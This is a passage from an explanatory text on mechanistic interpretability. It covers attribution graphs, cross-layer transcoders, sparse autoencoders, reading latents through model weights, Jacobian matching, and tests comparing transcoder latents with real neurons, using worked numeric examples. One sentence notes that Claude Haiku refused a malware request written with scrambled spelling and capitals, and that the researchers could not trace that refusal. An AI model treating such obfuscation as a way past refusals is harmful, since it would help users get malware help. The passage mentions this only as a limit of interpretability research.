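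Suppose s has an activation of 5 and writes along (2, −1), while t reads along (1, 0) at the same position. The direct route gives w_st = 2, so the edge is 5 × 2 = 10. If t is at a later position, the information has to go through a head. Suppose the head gives the source position an attention weight of 0.4 and its matrix W_O W_V swaps the two coordinates. The head then delivers 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (−0.4, 0.8). t reads the first coordinate, −0.4, and multiplying by the activation of 5 gives an edge of −2. The sum of all the edges into t is exactly the number that t's threshold is applied to.

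A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then add the strengths of all paths from each node to the output, and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The same calculation can show how much of an answer the latents explain. This measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that leads back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at an error term. On one sentence, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. When Haiku refused a malware request written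 with scrambled spelling and capitals, error terms made up almost all the nodes at the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### How Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest circuits found with these methods is for addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95, and the graph has parallel paths leading to the answer. One path uses approximate sizes to estimate a sum of around 92. Another uses only the last digits. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

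The combination latents are necessary because a single latent cannot detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Such a latent would turn on when the first number's contribution plus the second's exceeded a threshold. If it turned on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the four contributions together would exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent would also turn on for at least one of these, and neither sum is 5. Ordinary neurons have the same limitation, so here the transcoder's form also reflects a constraint on the model's neurons.

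To test the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of latents to the negative of their original values in the real model. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92. They note that the direct effect of one latent on another is almost certain to appear, because attention is frozen and the connection is linear. The real evidence comes from the indirect effects further along, most of which matched the graph in this case.

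Other groups have reproduced and extended the approach. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe joint work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire tested the approach on completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, a task for which earlier research had already identified the relevant neurons in GPT-2 Small. Using the graph, Goodfire quickly found latents that promote larger numbers. But some of the most influential ones promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another mattered only when the starting year was 11. The known neurons form a cleaner pattern. Goodfire selected its latents from a single prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

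### Connections that don't depend on the input

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas the weights apply to all of them. Dunefsky and colleagues designed transcoders partly to bridge this gap. For two latents at the same position, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is

a_s (d_s · e_t)

where d_s is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and e_t is the encoder direction of the later one. Only a_s depends on the input. With a cross-layer transcoder, d_s is the sum of the source's decoder directions for the layers in between. Researchers can therefore calculate the connection once, without running the model, and it holds for every text. In the addition example, these connections show that latents for sums ending in 5 receive input from the combination of 7 and 8 as well as that of 6 and 9.

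The weights connected here, d_s and e_t, belong to the transcoder, not the original model. The model's own matrices are used when the route passes through an attention head, which contributes W_O W_V, or when it starts from the table of token vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied that table by the encoder direction of one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could tell that the latent responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones, without looking at any text that activates it.

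Many of the connections are spurious because of interference. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, two random directions of length 1 have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. That is negligible for a single pair, but Goodfire's transcoder has 589,824 latents in total, so each has a vast number of accidental connections, some of them much larger. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the latents most strongly connected to one that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They then checked a sample of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections linked latents that were never active together.

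One remedy is to weight each connection by how the two latents behave on real text:

(d_s · e_t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting tokens more heavily the more active the target is. If the connection is 0.5 and this average is 4, the result is 2. If the two latents are never active together, it is 0. Sorting by this number made the connections of the games latent much easier to interpret.

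The correction makes the connection depend on a collection of texts again, which using weights was meant to avoid. It also boosts some tiny connections and can hide inhibition. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction deletes a connection that matters. Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject works better. Among the latents active on two-digit additions, Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of most connections without any correction.

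### Reading latents through the model's own matrices

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make more use of the model's weights. They multiply the directions of SAE latents by matrices from the model, which doesn't require any text. Multiplying the encoder direction by the table of token vectors shows which input tokens should activate the latent. Multiplying the decoder direction by the final matrix shows which output tokens the latent promotes. Multiplying the decoder direction by W_Q and W_K in the next layer shows how the latent would affect what each head attends to.

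They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and first looked for latents tied to a coherent group of tokens. For example, one in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A latent counted as coherent if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of latents in the Gemma models met these criteria, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle.

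In Llama, by contrast, almost no early latents promoted a coherent group of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Latents that recognised a coherent group of input tokens were common at the start and nearly absent after the first third of the model. An analysis of outputs alone would have missed these early latents. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to Gemma using one table for both input and output tokens, while Llama has two.

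The overall share of coherent latents means little, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a chosen layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the average share ranges from 10% to 50%, depending on how strict the cutoffs are. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because on the output side it stayed nearly the same whichever cutoffs they used.

They also ablated coherent latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama and compared each with an incoherent latent of similar size that was active at the same place. Removing the coherent latent typically changed the score of its top token by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the incoherent one. This confirms that the predicted effect occurs in the running model. But the comparison somewhat favors the coherent latent, because both ablations were scored on that latent's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect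 the incoherent latent to affect it.

The results on attention go further beyond what reading examples could show. Liu and Deng identified latents that, in at least one head, would direct over 95% of their attention to ten other latents. Ablating such a latent changed the attention from its position far more than ablating a matched one, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. Many latents may therefore help direct attention, which a description of the texts they appear in would leave out. The calculation is an approximation, because it rescales each latent separately while the model rescales the whole stream. Liu and Deng also use weights only to interpret the latents, whose directions come from an SAE fitted to activations.

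### Why attention is harder

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they can show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did. For some prompts, this leaves out the main step. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt connects the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show that the model chose "Sally" because that name had followed "Aunt" earlier.

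One obstacle is that each attention score depends on two positions. If 100 latents are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs to consider. Another obstacle is the number of routes information can take through the layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so information can cross a layer in 13 ways, counting the direct route along the residual stream. Over five layers this makes 371,293 routes, without counting the different positions they could go through.

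Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid the second problem by training an SAE on the stream at every layer and connecting only latents in adjacent layers. Each connection then passes through at most one head. For each head, they calculate how much of the connection it carries:

a_s a_t (d_t^T W_O W_V d_s) × attention weight

To explain the attention weight itself, they replace the stream at both positions with its SAE reconstruction. Before softmax, a head's score for a query position and a key position becomes

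Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (d_i^T W_Q^T W_K d_j) + terms for constants and errors

where i runs over the latents at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each term multiplies two activations by a fixed number, which depends on the SAE's decoder directions and the model's own W_Q and W_K. If the activations are 3 and 2 and the fixed number is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this showed that the relevant heads combine a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific one to attend to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle latents from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They also found that Haiku checks statements in an unexpected way. When it is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the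 two match and others do so if they clash, so Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Changing the colour latents from yellow to red in the queries of these heads was enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No".

When SAEs are used in place of transcoders, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs because the alternatives they tried left larger errors. One alternative was the multitoken transcoder, which an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as an encoder at the source position followed by a learned combination of the existing heads' attention patterns. A later paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), looks for small sets of directions within the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen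 3 4B, and splits the attention scores among them.

Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain attention, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores for all of them. A head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for the others are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the reasons for those low scores. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attend to the correct option because of latents that mark correct answers. The graph linked those latents to "1945" and to the mention of the war in the question, but error terms hid how the model had combined the two.

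## Why might an accurate description of activations miss what the weights compute?

Two models can produce the same activations at one layer and then use them differently, because the weights of the next layer differ. A method that uses only that layer's activations will describe both models identically, so its description can't show how either model uses them. The essay by Chughtai and Bushnaq mentioned earlier centers on this difficulty and contrasts "features of the activations" with "features of the model".

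Features of the activations are those that best summarise the statistical patterns in a layer's activations, for example the set that allows the shortest description of them in bits. Features of the model are the ones its computations use. To define these, Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a graph of the whole model in which each feature is a node and an edge means one feature helps to compute another. The right features would make this graph as simple as possible, with few edges and separate modules for separate jobs. They expect methods that decompose one layer at a time, such as SAEs, to find features of the activations instead. They give four examples to support this, but agree with their critics that the examples don't prove it, and point out that their title uses only the words "may be doomed" about the approach.

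### Patterns that the model ignores

The first example resembles the earlier two-neuron layer on restricted data. A model takes in two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but in all the available data the points (x, y) lie on a complicated curve. An SAE may well learn latents for different parts of that curve.

Some readers replied that researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing it while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes as expected. This can expose a pattern that has no effect, but an effect on the output doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. Suppose the model computes x + y, and y is always x² in the data. Removing a latent for the stretch of curve around (2, 4) changes the output from 6 to 0, but only because the latent carried the values of x and y. The model contains nothing about squares or curves. Another participant in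 the discussion added that a direction merely close to a real feature would also pass such a test.

### Too fine or too coarse

In the second example, the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might cover it with 500 latents, each for a tiny segment. The later layers might instead use 100 directions, which are coarser than the SAE's latents along most of the curve and much finer in a few places where small differences matter. An SAE trained on this layer has no information about which places those are.

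Reconstruction error doesn't help to find the right number of latents. Suppose, for example, that the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the latents' directions are evenly spaced, and only the nearest latent is active at each point. The average squared error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. It keeps falling as latents are added, whatever number the model's later layers use. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches the similar general conclusion that making an SAE wider refines its categories until every direction found in the data has its own latent. The paper warns that the results of such methods partly reflect the assumptions built into them.

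The number of latents allowed to be active also matters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data made by mixing known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions. At intermediate levels of sparsity, a small group of latents captured the space that each shape occupied. When more latents could be active, many redundant ones were active at each point and each became less specific. The researchers could recognise the best setting because they had made the shapes, but nobody has a list of the shapes in a language model's activations.

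### Colour and shape

The third example is a layer that represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Let red, blue, square and circle each have a direction of length 1, all at right angles, so that a red square is the sum of the red and square directions. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every object perfectly in two ways:

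| The four latents | Active for a red square | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1.41 |

The last number is √2, the length of the vector for a red square. Both sets have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty favours the joint latents however small λ is. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same problem with a "red triangle" latent, which gives equal reconstruction with fewer active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence of the problem in trained SAEs, where a latent can often be approximated as a mixture of a few simpler "meta-latents".

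Using joint latents instead of separate ones for colour and shape affects how the weights look. If there are two shapes, a later neuron that responds only to redness has one connection to a separate red latent, but two connections to joint latents. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 joint latents instead of 20 separate ones, and the neuron's single connection to red would appear as ten.

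Adding up the influence of "red square" and "red circle" gives the influence of "red" for the four kinds of object in the data, so one commenter thought the joint dictionary's lack of a separate "red" latent hardly matters. But a later layer could read the colour of a red triangle just as easily, and the dictionary has no latent for red triangles.

Another commenter objected that the activations alone show that colour and shape are separate, because the step from a red circle to a red square is the same as the step from a blue circle to a blue square. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, but answer that the model needn't use that structure. The next layer might contain a neuron that adds the red and square readings, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. This neuron is active only for red squares, so "red square" would be a real feature of the model. The current layer's activations are the same with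 or without this neuron, so only the next layer's weights show whether the model uses colour and shape separately or together.

They also acknowledge that sparsity doesn't always favour joint latents. If an input contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, nine joint latents would be active but only six separate ones. A well-tuned SAE would then learn colours and shapes separately. But this wouldn't show that the model uses them separately, because the sparsest description of the activations need not suit the model's later computations.

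### When a sparse description is unique

These examples depend on the same activations having several good descriptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions there is only one. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary of M, and that the features occur in every combination of K, at varied strengths. No other dictionary can then describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

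The paper's example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person sees a tree on its own and needs two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", instead of one. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are therefore more efficient when the data are varied. The theorem doesn't apply to the colour and shape example because its data aren't varied enough. Some combinations of two features are missing, since red never appears with blue, or square with circle.

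It is uncertain how closely real activations meet such conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that older uniqueness theorems require the active features to be exactly sparse and well spread, and that features in real networks violate this because they occur together. But Peng and colleagues also have evidence that SAEs are more stable than their reputation suggests. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs. When SAEs were trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched between them.

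This weakens one of Chughtai and Bushnaq's supporting points, their finding that SAE latents depend heavily on the text used for training, and is harder to reconcile with the view that latents are mostly accidents of the data. Still, a latent that reappears in every SAE could be a stable feature of the activations that later layers don't read.

### By-products of a calculation

In the fourth example, a layer needs several neurons to compute one number, which creates directions in its activations that nothing uses. A ReLU neuron can't compute x² by itself, but a sum of a few neurons can approximate it. Three are enough to get the whole numbers from 0 to 3 exactly right:

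ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3, the hidden vector is (3, 2, 1), and the next layer reads only 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. This is the dot product of the hidden vector with (1, 2, 2). The table compares it with a second model that has the same neurons but reads along a different direction:

| x | Hidden vector | Read along (1, 2, 2) | Read along (1, −2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
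| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 |

The first model squares x, and the second computes whether x is odd. Their hidden vectors are identical, so the vectors alone can't show which of the two a model computes. The direction in which the vectors vary most doesn't show it either. That direction is roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), about 36 degrees from the squaring model's weights, (1, 2, 2). It gives the most weight to the first neuron, which the squaring model weights least.

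When the next matrix has only one row, anyone can find the right direction by looking at that row. Chughtai and Bushnaq give a larger example in which no single row reveals it. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. The layer writes its results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, so the results overlap there too. Each function occupies ten dimensions of the hidden activations, and perhaps only one of them matters later.

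An SAE trained on these activations would find many directions related to each function. These directions could look interpretable from the texts that activate them most, because they would all be active on roughly the right inputs. The problem would appear only when someone traced their effects on the next layer and found many complicated connections. One commenter doubted that such by-products are common enough in practice to overwhelm an SAE, and the essay doesn't measure how common they are.

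Another reader reproduced a small version of the example and recovered the right direction from gradients. In the squaring model, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden vector is (1, 2, 2) at every input, which gives the direction. But the gradient contains information about the next layer's weights, the information Chughtai and Bushnaq say is missing, and they list gradients among the possible remedies. A participant had tried a related approach, training for sparse attributions, and found the training brittle.

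### Do transcoders avoid these problems?

A transcoder has to predict a layer's output from its input, so it partly reflects what the weights do. This helps in the squaring example because the transcoder's target is the number 9 instead of the vector (3, 2, 1), so the target doesn't include the unused directions. The transcoder may still need several ReLU latents to compute the square, so Chughtai and Bushnaq expect standard transcoders to have some difficulty.

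Transcoders can still learn latents for patterns in the data that the model ignores, or latents that merge separate features. A reader gave the example of a layer that only rotates the plane, applied to data that lie on a curve. If the layer turns (x, y) into (−y, x), a transcoder could learn a latent that activates on the part of the curve near (2, 4) and writes (−4, 2). With enough such latents it would be accurate on all the data, although the layer just multiplies every point by the same matrix. A transcoder can also predict a layer's output as accurately from "red square" and "blue circle" latents as from separate latents for colour and shape.

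Transcoders can also divide a computation too finely. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues give the example of the addition circuit in Claude Haiku 3.5. The transcoder's latents for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, form a lookup table, which could need up to 100 entries to cover every pair. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. If so, the table gives the right sums but leaves out the structure that makes them easy to compute.

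*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* tried to prevent this by training latents to depend on as few earlier latents as possible. In a small language model, one latent that was active on capitalised words following "of" still depended on 169 earlier latents, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. The training had failed to find the one general "of" direction that this computation needed.

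The post reports Bushnaq's argument that the problem may be fundamental. A model may use both a broad direction, such as "animal", and specific ones, such as "elephant". Suppose "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for an elephant is (1, 1). If a dictionary has a latent for each and both are active, they add up to (2, 1), which counts the animal part twice. The elephant latent could instead write only (0, 1), but then no latent has the full elephant direction. Researchers often work around this by grouping related latents by hand.

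An accurate description of activations can be divided up differently from the model's own computation. One commenter on the essay thought this might be an advantage, because people can study a computation at several levels of detail. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would work for neurons, which describe a layer's activations with no error. Every feature is some combination of neurons, so the whole task is to find the right combinations.

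Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, separates two concerns that people in this dispute tend to mix. The first is simplicity, meaning whether an explanation divides a mechanism in the cleanest way. Covering a curve with hundreds of latents makes the model harder to understand, but the explanation can still be true. The second is mechanistic faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reaches the model's outputs by the same internal steps as the model. Olah considers faithfulness the more serious concern because an unfaithful explanation can mislead people about what the model would do on other inputs.

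On this point, Olah is in some ways more critical of transcoders than Chughtai and Bushnaq are. An SAE only describes what the activations contain, and Olah thinks many of its flaws are acceptable as long as that description is accurate. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can be accurate on the data and still get the computation wrong.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah's toy model shows this happening when the true computation is known exactly. The layer takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons for each:

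y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p, account for 5% of the data, much more than it would by chance. This input has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else.

The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which is active on p and writes p. Its contribution to the output is

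p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ here is a scale and not the sparsity penalty. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the latent writes exactly p. It is off for an input with a single 1. The latents for the first three positions also shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

The original layer has no mechanism specific to p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model hasn't. Handling p in the normal way takes three active latents, while memorising it takes only one, so memorising is sparser. Olah found that memorising latents appear when p is repeated often and the sparsity penalty is strong, and that the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength determines how much memorising occurs.

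The transcoder's outputs match the real layer's at p, but they can differ when the input changes. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers only the first output to 0.9. In the transcoder, with the numbers above, the memorising latent's activation falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs to 0.9. Someone reading the transcoder would also conclude that the layer's first output depends on all three inputs, when it depends only on the first.

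Olah argues that a transcoder's method can diverge only so far from the model's, because the transcoder must reproduce the model's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after each step would have little room to use different methods. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because it can take the shortcuts described earlier.

The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* has two layers and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a neuron in the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it did so with a lookup table in the first layer and no latents in the second. Its explanation therefore leaves out the step that combines the comparisons.

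### Matching the Jacobian

Since the memorising latent gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes, Olah proposes training transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian too. Comparing weights directly is awkward because you can reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. None of these changes affect the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of the rank-one matrices formed from the input and output weights of each active neuron.

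Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the first three positions at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real layer | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Memorising latent | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing the full matrices at every step would take far too much computation in a real model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference here is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to the full penalty of 6.

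In the toy model, the added penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three positions remained slightly off. Olah presents the result as preliminary. One weakness is that training could exploit the penalty through latents that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the transcoder's Jacobian with little loss of sparsity.

It may not be desirable for a transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will contain one strong direction for that feature and up to nine weak ones from the overlap. A transcoder that copied all these directions would also copy side effects of superposition.

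Sparsity also limits how well a transcoder can match the real Jacobian. Each active latent contributes one rank-one matrix, so the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active latents. At p the real Jacobian has rank three, so no transcoder with fewer than three active latents can match it. Lindsey and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by replacing latents with small matrices that switch on and off, each of which can have a rank in the hundreds. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* instead trains SAEs so that the Jacobian connecting latents before and after a layer is sparse. Experiments are needed to tell whether transcoders for real language models have the mismatch seen in the toy model. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, compared Jacobians directly.

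### What the weights leave out

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three approaches. Researchers could build better guesses about the model's structure into their methods, but they would have to get most of those guesses from the decompositions they are trying to improve. They could use activations or gradients from several layers at once. Or they could split the weights directly into mechanisms, without first looking for features in the activations.

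One critic of the essay argued that people concerned with safety can't learn what they most want to know from weights alone. Someone who understood every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights might be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. The critic therefore thinks researchers work with activations partly because activations connect the model to things in the world, and not only because there are fewer numbers to study.

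This is a good reason to keep using data to interpret the parts a method finds, and it agrees with Olah's earlier point that weights mean little until one knows what the activations stand for. It is a weaker reason to let patterns in the activations decide what the parts are. In the squaring example, finding out what x measures requires data, but only the next layer's weights show that the model squares it.

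## Do learned features match the weights when this is tested?

Only some learned features match the weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 publicly available transcoders, the latents that agreed best with the model's weights were close copies of single neurons, and most of the others had no clear counterpart in the layer. Latents can score well on reconstruction and readability without agreeing with the model's computation. Reconstruction is how accurately the latents reproduce a layer's activations, and readability is how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. Agreement is whether the latents read, write and respond to changes as the weights do.

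### Latents that copy neurons

The 13 transcoders imitate gated MLPs in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A strongly active neuron in such an MLP can be approximated as having two effective encoders: the sum of its two weight rows for positive activations and their difference for negative ones. The approximation works best when the neuron's two projections are similar in size. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of activation, when comparing neurons with latents.

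They then measured the cosine similarity between each latent and each neuron, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. Such matches are very unlikely to be accidental, because a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 units by this count in a stream of 2,560 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction would typically be below 0.1.

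Neuron features are a minority of latents, but they are active much more often than the rest. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, 6% of the transcoder's latents were neuron features, and they accounted for 58% of all activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 83%. Much of the increase is because the larger model has more neurons but a transcoder of the same width. These figures use a cutoff of 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, the share of active latents that were neuron features ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders, and was about half for many of them.

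Neuron features also behave like their neurons. Given one token where a typical neuron feature is active and one where it isn't, the neuron's activation correctly identifies which is which about 98% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the features are active only about a third as often as their neurons.

### Comparing Jacobians

A latent that doesn't match any single neuron could still capture something real, such as a combination of several neurons. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the real MLP. They treated the two matrices as long lists of numbers and took the cosine similarity:

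alignment = Σ A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other latents alone. The pattern was similar in other layers and models, where those latents usually reached around 0.1.

An alignment of 0.3 is partly explained by the small number of active latents, which limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian. In Olah's absolute-value example, a latent that copies one of the three neurons active on the repeated input has an alignment of 0.58 with the real Jacobian on that input, and no single latent can do better. But in late layers, keeping only as many real neurons as the transcoders had active latents gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders', without any training, so the limit on rank doesn't fully explain their low alignment.

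In the same example, the memorising latent, which combines all three neurons, also scores 0.58, so the test doesn't favour only copies. If the unmatched latents in real transcoders were combinations of active neurons, they could have scored well too. The example also shows a weakness of the test, because a latent with the wrong mechanism gets the highest score available to a single latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared responses only to very small changes, so their results leave open how well the transcoders would predict the effects of larger interventions.

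### Training again from a different random start

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If latents correspond to something in the model, a second run with a different seed should find them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier research in which most latents differed between SAEs trained with different seeds. They repeated the experiment with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, counting a latent as found again if the other run had one with an encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7. These transcoders use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, here 64, and sets the rest to zero.

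| Latents in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only doubled the number of latents that both runs found. In the widest one, 2% of latents reappeared in the other run, and about half of these were neuron features. SAEs trained on the MLP's output showed the same pattern more strongly. Between two SAEs that differed only in their seed, 83% of the latents that resembled neurons reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others.

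Transcoders that use JumpReLU are an important exception. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 reappeared in a second run, and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the rest are. They may be real parts of the computation that don't correspond to neurons, or stable patterns in the data that any well-trained dictionary would find. The low Jacobian alignment of unmatched latents in other JumpReLU transcoders makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible, and Peng and colleagues' finding that many SAE latents recur in larger SAEs is compatible with it. But nobody has tested these latents.

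Another clue is how far latents move during training. In a TopK transcoder, the trained encoders of neuron features were typically at right angles to their random starting directions. The encoders of the other latents had a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, so they kept a good part of their random initialization. This was much less true of the JumpReLU transcoder, where most latents that were ever active had moved a long way.

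When the researchers started the encoders along neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore fit the layer equally well while most of their encoders point in different directions, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

### What the unmatched latents contribute

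Reconstructing a layer's output more accurately doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better. As described earlier, a small set of highly active neurons, corrected by one trained linear map, preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because they trained the linear map partly to lower the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction error and a sparsity constraint.

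Addition allows a more direct test. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. In a transcoder for this layer with 131,072 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. The output directions of 63 were close to that of a neuron, and the other 24 were less similar. They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the real MLP's output and measured how often the model still added correctly:

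| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | No noticeable change |

They suggest that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training, since removing only them has no effect. But removing them along with the 63 lowers performance by another 45 percentage points, which is hard to explain if they are only artefacts. The two groups may overlap in what they contribute, so that removing the 24 has no effect as long as the 63 remain.

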